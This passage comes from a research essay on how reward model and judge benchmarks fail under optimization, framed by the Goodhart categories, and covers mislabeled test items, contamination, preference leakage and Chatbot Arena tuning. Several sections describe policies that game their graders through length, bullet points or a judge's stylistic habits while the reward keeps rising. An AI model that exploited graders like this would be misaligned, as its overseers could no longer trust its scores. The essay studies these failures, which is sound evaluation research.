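| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% |

The effect is similar for pairs of answers. If 5% of pairs are mislabeled, a reward model that identifies the better answer 80% of the time will be marked wrong on 20% of the correctly labeled pairs and 80% of the mislabeled ones. Keeping only those pairs would raise the share of wrong labels to about 17%.

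This is regressional Goodhart in the making of the standard. The makers want difficult items and measure difficulty by failure rate, so errors in the answer key add noise to the measure. Once models are good enough, the filter also produces extremal Goodhart. A high failure rate usually means that an ordinary item is hard, but when every strong model fails an item, the more likely cause may be an error in the key.

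### What the audits found

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, used this kind of filter, keeping a question only if leading models failed it. Reviewers were not expected to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, which made it easier for wrong answer keys to get through.

FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI literature agent and outside experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation, according to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

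Phan and colleagues responded with their own audits, finding an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% in one and about 18% in another covering biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between the two teams comes from how they counted. Phan's team also ran a bug bounty and started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising.

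In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Experts judged each question and answer, with repeated attempts by several models as a cross-check, and passed 668 items unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed fixes for items that looked repairable, and a third group decided between them, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 went into a separate set marked as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation, so not all 1,143 revised items had wrong answer keys.

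One question with a wrong answer key was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is used for both. The answer marked correct was that the rate is below 1 because of small numerical differences in the hardware, but in theory it is exactly 1.

GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 47% on text-only items where the question or answer had changed. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because models helped find and check the errors, which could have biased the new answer keys toward answers that models tend to give. None of these audits covered the questions that the original filter rejected, so we can't use them to determine how much of the error rate the filter caused.

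Evidence from programming is closer to a direct test. SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code by running tests on it, and three software engineers had independently vetted each of its 500 tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If the tasks that the model did solve were all sound, the fault rate was 16% in the full set and 59% in the part that the model found hard. (OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into training data, which is a separate problem.)

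*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judge models without expert labels. A language model writes two conversations and plants a flaw in one. The researchers audited a random 120 of the 703 usable pairs by hand, across the full range of difficulty, and found 17 that were ambiguous or mislabeled, concentrated among the hardest pairs.

### Do reward model tests use this filter?

Some expert-built test sets also filter by difficulty, but less strictly. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for AI agents, used three small models to sort pairs into easy, medium and hard, and took mainly the medium ones, which avoids the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. Tang and colleagues drop the hardest 5% of their pairs and any pair on which every judge gives the same verdict. They note that pairs every judge gets wrong are likely to be mislabeled.

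Akyürek and colleagues, following HealthBench, offer a "Hard" subset made up of the tasks with the lowest average scores. It contains half of their tasks, so the share of faulty ones can at most double. If it contained only a tenth, that share could rise up to tenfold.

Wrong answer keys may also distort rankings less than scores. The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table kept the same order after the corrections, except that one tie was broken, although the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. When Tang and colleagues put the hardest 5% of pairs back in, the top ten judges stayed in the same order. This fits the earlier result that random label errors shrink the differences between scores without reversing their order. I would trust this pattern less when two reward models are nearly equal, or when a weaker model makes the same mistake that produced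 the wrong key.

### What does expertise change?

Expertise probably reduces random error, though the data here don't isolate its effect. Akyürek and colleagues' experts had a higher kappa than the raters for the two general preference datasets discussed earlier. But those raters had to choose between whole answers, while the experts answered yes-or-no questions about written criteria, which is easier. The medical review also suggests that the task matters a lot. It reports that agreement between judge models and human experts was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information, and 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety.

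A panel reduces random error further. If three experts each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, their majority vote mislabels 10.4%. But if their training has taught all three to overlook the same problem, and the correct label depends on that problem in 10% of pairs, the vote is wrong on at least those pairs. Adding more experts with the same training doesn't fix this. Agreement figures can't reveal such a bias, because it makes the experts agree. The 2.4% figure for physicians shows that they rarely differ in overall strictness, but it would be the same if all of them were too strict.

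Experts may share a bias toward length, since the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study tended to prefer longer answers. As with ordinary raters, a shared bias like this favors reward models that have copied it, and it makes causal Goodhart possible once a policy trains on the panel's preferences.

### What the written rules leave out

Grading rules also cover only what somebody wrote down. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, but the 93.9% agreement applies only to the listed criteria and doesn't measure whether any are missing. They also required each criterion to be objective and to test a single thing. That makes grading more consistent, but it excludes qualities that experts recognize and can't easily reduce to a yes-or-no statement. For example, an answer about chest pain could mention every listed warning sign and still be too confusing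 for any physician to give to a patient.

The number of criteria per case is partly a design choice. *ClinConsensus* has 30 physician-written criteria for every case, while HealthBench has a median of 11. *ClinConsensus* also gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its criteria. The two sets use different kinds of cases, so the difference in counts doesn't show that HealthBench omits two thirds of what matters.

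The best measurement of omissions comes from software, where tests serve as the rules. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. For 9.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, the problem they chose most often was that the tests checked too little of the request, so an incomplete solution could pass. When AI agents did the same review, the figure was 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in some way and withdrew its recommendation.

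Among answers written without the criteria in mind, those that meet more criteria are usually better in other ways too, so an omission from the criteria acts like noise and contributes to regressional Goodhart. Strong selection can lead to extremal Goodhart by favoring answers that meet every criterion and neglect everything else. Training on the criteria can produce causal Goodhart, because a policy can add the listed content directly. In adversarial Goodhart, a writer with a different goal uses the gaps in the criteria to pursue it without lowering the score.

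### What re-auditing repairs

Wrong keys are easier to find because models tend to fail the questions that have them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly, then checked them by hand. The check found two wrong keys in a 28-question exam. Other flagged questions were hard or depended on images, so deleting every failed question would have removed good ones.

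Checking only the failures misses items where the key is wrong and the models make the same mistake, because the models pass them. Repairs therefore tend to raise scores. Adding a random sample of passed items to the audit would show how many such errors remain and would help find tests that are too lenient, which failures alone never expose.

To get more agreement from limited expert time, *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting language models, recommends that experts label items independently before discussing them, then reconcile only selected cases. However, discussion can also produce agreement by persuading the less confident expert, so the original labels are worth keeping. A developer can then use them to check whether one reward model beats another only on disputed items. The uncertain set in *HLE-Verified* allows a similar check for answer keys. Where experts disagree because a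 prompt lacks context, adding the context may remove the disagreement.

None of this reveals a bias that every expert shares or a quality that no rule mentions. To find a shared bias, the developer needs experts with different training. One way to find a missing quality is to ask experts which they prefer overall among answers that score equally under the rules. If they consistently prefer one kind of answer, they are responding to something the rules left out.

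## What happens beyond the outputs a standard was checked on?

Auditing a test set makes it more reliable for the kinds of answers it contains. Selection and training favor answers with unusually high scores, which may be unlike anything in the set. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 4 answers is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest-scoring of 60,000 is about 4.3 above. Fewer than one ordinary answer in 100,000 scores that high, so a test set of a few thousand ordinary answers would probably contain none.

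Regressional Goodhart is a problem even among ordinary answers, whereas extremal Goodhart arises only outside their range. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, relates this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation.

### Too simple, or suddenly different

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of extremal Goodhart. In the first, the measure is too simple. Suppose that quality depends on length L, in hundreds of words, as 10L − 0.5L². Extra words help less and less, and eventually they hurt. But a rater's grades follow a straight line, 7.5L + 2.

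| Length in words | Grade | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 250 | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| 400 | 32 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 152 | 0 |

On answers of 100 to 400 words, the grade is off by at most about 1.1 points, so this rater would pass any reasonable check. But selecting for the highest grade would then favor the worthless 2,000-word answer.

In the second version, the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, a rater might check every step of a two-page proof but judge a forty-page proof by how confident and well organized it looks. The grades would then track correctness on short proofs but mostly presentation on long ones.

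A developer is more likely to catch the first version, because its errors show a pattern even inside the checked range. The straight line runs slightly too low in the middle, and a careful analyst might fit a curve instead. But thousands of short proofs would reveal nothing about how the second rater handles long ones. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that the sharp change makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

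Human raters become unreliable when the work exceeds their competence. They still give grades, and they may agree with one another because they all fall back on the same signs of quality. The robotic hand that only seemed to grasp a ball shows that raters can also be misled on a task that any of them could have done themselves.

Expert sets are more likely to be too simple. Their wrong answers usually come from the models available when the experts built the set, so a reward model can do well by recognizing those models' mistakes, but newer models make different ones. Judge models can fail in both ways, and developers often check them only on ordinary outputs.

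### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues probably observed this kind of failure in an experiment that used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the small reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score followed two formulas:

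best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

They interpreted the two terms using the Goodhart categories. The small model's score grew roughly in proportion to d, and they attributed the gap between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attributed the declining term, β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy's answers were leaving the range on which the small model had trained. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this reading, but it remains an interpretation of a fitted curve. Heavy-tailed noise could also make the gold score rise and fall under best-of-n, though not below its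 starting point.

The experiment can't show where human standards break down, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If the policy had found nonsense that the gold model scored highly, the results would have counted it as an improvement. The gold model was fixed and perfectly consistent, whereas people get tired and change their minds. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to human raters, because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the gold model and the small models made the same mistake, a policy could exploit it without lowering the gold score. Human ratings might therefore have peaked earlier than the gold score did.

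### Does a good score predict good training?

A more practical test is to train policies with many reward models and see whether the reward models that score well on a standard produce the best results. If standards are reliable mainly near the answers they were checked on, a reward model's score should predict its results in best-of-n sampling better than its results in reinforcement learning, which changes what the policy writes.

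The results in *RewardBench 2* fit this prediction. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one policy on seven tests, and benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The reward models that suited the policy all raised its average to about 60, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

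Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models did badly in these cases. The plateau at 60 need not be a Goodhart failure, since extra accuracy may stop mattering beyond some point. The drop is more worrying because the benchmark score does not reveal it.

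Most other tests of reinforcement learning also found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set, as one would expect if part of the problem is that the policy's outputs differ from the answers the benchmark checked. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks.

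A benchmark can predict results after training much better when it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared two benchmarks using 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results after training, while scores on the paper's own benchmark, built to test cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

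*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes one way a good benchmark score can mislead. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy toward longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths much more stable. The report concludes that such weaknesses mattered more for training than the benchmark score did.

### Right for the wrong reasons

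The clearest case involves two graders that scored nearly the same on standard tests. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. They trained copies of the same policy with two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

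Lai and colleagues then looked at the graders' reasons. In one example, someone is upset about a presentation that went badly. One answer offers comfort and some advice in bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A grader that prefers the first answer for its bullet points has picked the right answer for the wrong reason. The table shows how often this happened among each grader's correct choices.

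| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reason, RRM-32B | Wrong reason, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

This would explain the collapse as extremal Goodhart. Among the test pairs, bullet points and kindness often go together, so a grader can rely on either one and get the same accuracy. Once a policy puts bullet points in every answer, only the grader that looks for kindness is still useful. (Since training produced the extra bullet points, the failure is also partly causal.)

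Training a grader on the labels alone can make its reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices made for the wrong reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

Lai and colleagues propose a stricter score, which counts a grader's choice as correct only if the reason for it is also right. This score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. I would be cautious about these figures because they come from a handful of graders, two of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give the approved reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the approved reasons and also decided whether each grader's reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, but the stricter score still depends on a judge model.

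### When accuracy isn't the problem

A reward model with a high score can also train a policy badly for a reason unrelated to Goodhart's law. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can do so if the rewards it gives vary too little.

Suppose a policy tends to write three answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order. The reward model's pairwise accuracy on these answers is 100%. But reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to how far each answer's score is from the average, and these scores are all close to it. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the scores' variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

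To test this, researchers compressed a gold model's scores without changing their order. Policies trained on the compressed scores improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models whose scores varied more. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of those less accurate models worked better than the original gold model. Its advantage didn't last, because with longer training an inaccurate reward model can stop helping earlier or start doing harm.

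This isn't a Goodhart failure, because a higher score always means a better answer, however far the policy moves. Best-of-n isn't affected, since it uses only the order of the scores. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model may separate one policy's answers well but give nearly identical scores to another's. This might explain some of the poor results that *RewardBench 2* reports with mismatched base models.

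Shang and colleagues describe a related problem with partial credit. They trained a policy on prompts with two requirements and gave each answer half a point for each requirement it met. When one requirement was much easier than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could work better, although it gave less information about each answer. They also show that some errors are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes. Pairwise accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, so a low correlation between accuracy and training results isn't enough to diagnose a Goodhart failure.

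The training curves help distinguish these cases. If the reward rises while quality falls, as with RRM-32B, the reward is no longer a good measure of the goal. If both barely change, the scores probably vary too little for the model to learn from.

### How judges age

Models improve quickly, so a judge trained on last year's answers soon has to grade a different kind of answer. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect using difficult mathematics problems with known solutions. They divided nine language models into an older, weaker group (17% to 26% of problems solved in one attempt) and a mostly newer, stronger group (42% to 50%). They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, both written by the same model.

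All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of that loss may have nothing to do with age, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder for any judge to spot. A better measure of the effect of age is how much a judge improves on the stronger group's answers when it trains on answers of that kind. These improvements ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points.

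A judge's loss on stronger answers can differ considerably from its gain after retraining. One judge lost 4.1 points on the stronger answers but gained only 0.3 from retraining, so it probably lost points mainly because the answers were harder. Another judge, trained from the same base model with a different method, lost 5.5 points and gained 7.0.

Judges trained on the stronger answers performed fairly well on the weaker ones, from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on the weaker answers. New questions often lowered performance more than new answers did. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points.

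These losses are moderate, and nobody was trying to fool the judges. Losses can be larger on more unusual outputs. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), several safety judges did little better than chance at matching human labels on outputs from attempts to elicit harmful content, though humans labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged.

Switching to a newer or larger judge doesn't always help. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion-parameter model brought a robust gain. Larger Qwen3 models and newer MiniMax releases brought no comparable gain over their immediate predecessors. Changing the judge can also change a policy's score even when its answers stay the same, which makes results from before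 and after the change hard to compare.

### What fresh labels repair

The obvious remedy is to collect labels on the answers that the policy writes now. Gao and colleagues worked out what this would do to their reinforcement learning curve. If a developer divides training into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each one, the gold score becomes

gold score = d × (α − β × log(d / k))

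The declining term now depends on the distance covered in one round, not the total distance. With four rounds, the peak is four times as high and four times as far from the starting policy. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

Razin and colleagues measured how fresh labels change a reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixes of pairs from the policy itself and pairs from an existing dataset of other models' answers.

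| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A developer who tested these models only on the existing dataset would choose the first one, which is the worst at judging the policy's own answers. The test should therefore include fresh labels, as should the training data. A mixture seems to be the best compromise, since the model with 75% fresh pairs gets nearly all the benefit and loses only 3 points on the existing dataset.

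Singh and colleagues found something similar with judges. They took three judges trained on the weaker group's answers and continued training them on the stronger group's. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of answers shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one judge, from 3.2 to 0.8 for another and from 1.6 to 0.4 for the third.

In all these experiments, the source of the labels was reliable by design. Gao and colleagues and Razin and colleagues used gold models, and Singh and colleagues used problems with known solutions, so a stronger model's answers were no harder to label correctly. When humans provide the labels, fresh ones help only as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once the answers exceed the raters' competence, more labels only train the reward model to repeat their mistakes. Developers can look for that point by mixing in answers that they already know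 to be right or wrong, at increasing levels of difficulty, and noting where the raters' accuracy starts to fall.

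## When does training on a standard break it?

New labels help when a policy's answers have moved beyond the ones raters checked. They help less when training has changed why answers get high grades, which is causal Goodhart. By Garrabrant's test, this failure can appear when you act to raise scores, but not when you only look for cases that already have high scores.

By this test, choosing among finished reward models is safe from causal Goodhart, because the choice doesn't change how any of them works. A developer who downloads fifty and keeps the top scorer may still be misled by the winner's curse or by the raters' shared habits. Training a reward model on the benchmark does change how the model works, so it is exposed to causal Goodhart. If one of the fifty was already trained on the benchmark, choosing by score will tend to pick it.

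Manheim and Garrabrant describe three causal cases (metric manipulation, an intermediary and a shared cause), and each has a rough counterpart in the standards used for reward models and chat models.

### Test items in the training data

Training on test items comes close to metric manipulation. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of new pairs correctly and has memorized the labels of a tenth of the test. It scores

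0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 100% = 77.5%

and the extra 2.5 points say nothing about how it will rank new pairs. If some of the memorized labels are wrong, they count in its favor too.

Developers often train on a standard by accident. Lambert explains that they scrape training data from websites that list benchmark questions, and that people type those questions into chatbots, whose logs can become training data for later models.

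A well-documented case involves RewardBench, the first widely used reward model benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) assembled about 82,000 preference pairs from public datasets and trained two reward models, one of which led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. In the first version of the data, 5,402 prompts overlapped with RewardBench's. A cleaned version reduced this to 445. Most of the overlap came from a dataset in which a Llama model had written both the prompts and the answers. The model may have reproduced prompts it saw in training.

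The overlap probably did less harm than one would expect from the count. The prompts matched RewardBench's, but Llama generated new answers to them, and the preference labels came from another reward model. So the Skywork models were trained on the test's prompts but not, at least through this data, on its labels. The problem could still spread, because other developers used the same data, which Liu and colleagues credit with improving many of the leaderboard's top models.

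Developers usually look for contamination by searching for word sequences that appear in both the training data and the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, though about 23% of the examples it flagged were false alarms. This kind of search can miss paraphrased questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) therefore also compares the meanings of training prompts and test questions, then has Claude Opus 4.6 judge the suspicious cases.

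Writing new prompts for a test is safer than reusing existing ones. But of the nine reward model tests that *RewardBench 2* compares, only *RewardBench 2* itself and the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark used unseen prompts.

### Features that raters respond to

Length is the obvious intermediary, since a developer can train a policy to write longer answers without making it cover anything more.

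Evidence that raters respond to such features comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × d)))

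where d is the difference in length divided by the two lengths' sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word pieces) differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates γ from the votes, along with the strengths. If γ were 1, an answer twice as long as one from an equally strong model would win 58% of the time.

The full version also counts headers, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

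This doesn't prove that length itself won the votes. If a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and more accurate, the regression attributes some of the effect of accuracy to style. A more direct test is to change the length, as in the earlier experiment with lawyers, where lengthening the weaker answers made them more popular.

A public example of tuning for voters emerged in April 2025. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena, and the site's operators described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison (2025)). Mark Zuckerberg later said that the version Meta released ranked lower because it had no such tuning, in an interview that Willison also quotes. Neither the operators nor Zuckerberg specified in these statements what Meta had changed, so some of the higher score may have reflected better answers.

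### One model family on both sides

A strong language model often supplies training data and then judges the models trained on that data. Learning from its answers may well improve a student model, but it also teaches the student to write in a style that this judge grades highly. Quality and grades both rise, as in the shared-cause case, but differences in grades between students partly reflect which model supplied their training data.

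Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair of students. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the student's average is 50%. Each judge rates its own student 10 points above that average, so the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%.

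| Teachers and judges | Leakage, Mistral-7B students | Leakage, Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row mean only that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agreed about the students. If both had the same bias, this measure would not detect it.

The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For the first pair of Mistral students, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' series, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same companies. Leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the related teacher, with no clear threshold below which it vanished.

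Reward models usually learn from preferences rather than by imitating answers. In another experiment, the large models only chose between pairs of answers, the students trained on those choices, and leakage was 5.2%. A reward model might inherit more of the labeler's preferences than these students did, because its task is to reproduce the labels, but Li and colleagues didn't test reward models.

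Leakage can occur even when neither the judge nor the student recognizes the other. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance or worse. But a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teachers' habits, which the students had picked up by imitation, without any information about the judge. Rewriting the answers in a different style reduced the leakage between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

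The judges disagreed, but one of them could still have been right. Li and colleagues therefore also examined human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's rate of errors in favor of these models was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of errors against them. Estimating the bias on separate examples and correcting for it reduced the gap to 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help in this test.

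### One leaderboard, two routes

Chatbot Arena has also been the subject of a dispute involving both selection and intervention. It ranks chat models, not reward models, but researchers check reward models against human labels similar to its votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and suspected that the site showed them to voters too rarely.

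Singh's team first complained about selection, because companies could test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, had published this policy that March and also offered companies up to 20% of the votes on their models. The team counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google. These counts are approximate because the team identified anonymous models by asking the models who had made them.

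To see what a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval extended about 21 points either way. If these were 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average through luck alone, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The gap can still do harm, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the luck.

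The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated private testing and reported in one passage a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that fresh votes would remove it. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is good, which is fair when the variants really differ. But Willison objected that an earlier reply from the site had avoided the main issue, that companies could hide their worse results.

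The second complaint was that private tests also give companies data they can train on. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, its share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Those prompts can help predict future ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues then trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o to judge their answers against a Llama model's. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

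| Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU fell slightly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The model may instead have become better at answering the questions people ask there, a skill that a multiple-choice test would hardly measure. The experiment clearly intervened on the standard, but whether this caused a Goodhart failure depends on how much of the gain was real.

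LMArena objected that a language model had judged the answers, so the result didn't show that human votes would change as much. The researchers had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's human rankings. But this correlation holds for existing models, and training on Arena data could break it. Preference leakage may also have contributed to the result if many of the training answers came from OpenAI's models, since the judge was also an OpenAI model.

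The site has since changed some of its rules. In July 2025 it tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of the votes. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, also requires companies that give the public early access to a model to confirm in writing that they will release that same model. Companies may still test several private variants and receive conversation data from them.

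These rules address selection better than they address training. Collecting new votes removes the luck that helped one variant win. But if a company has trained its model to suit the voters' tastes, new voters with the same tastes will also prefer it.

### Why reinforcement learning does both

Each round of reinforcement learning begins with selection, because training makes the policy's high-scoring answers more likely. This also changes the answers the policy writes in the next round, which is an intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a similar process, since each generation comes from the survivors of the one before.

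In theory, the process could amount to pure selection. If the developer subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / β)

The ideal policy only changes how often each of the starting policy's possible answers appears. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are padded, and these score 2 points higher than the rest. Under the ideal policy, the share of padded answers rises to 45% when β is 1 and to 86% when β is 0.5.

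Real training isn't this precise, because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt. It may learn to write longer answers on questions where length allowed more coverage, then also write longer answers on questions where there is nothing to add. Length then stops indicating coverage, as in the intermediary case.

A developer could adapt Garrabrant's test to separate the two effects. They would use best-of-n on the starting policy, raising n until its answers have the same average score as the trained policy's, then have people compare the two sets. If people find the trained policy's answers worse despite equal scores, selection alone can't explain the difference. This works only for modest gains, because best-of-n needs an enormous number of samples to reach very high scores.

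Developers can also turn selection into intervention by hand. A developer might train a reward model, check it on a benchmark, change the training data and try again. Each step only selects among finished models, but each new model builds on the last one selected. After many rounds, the benchmark has shaped the reward model even though no benchmark items appeared in the training data.

### What hidden items and style controls repair

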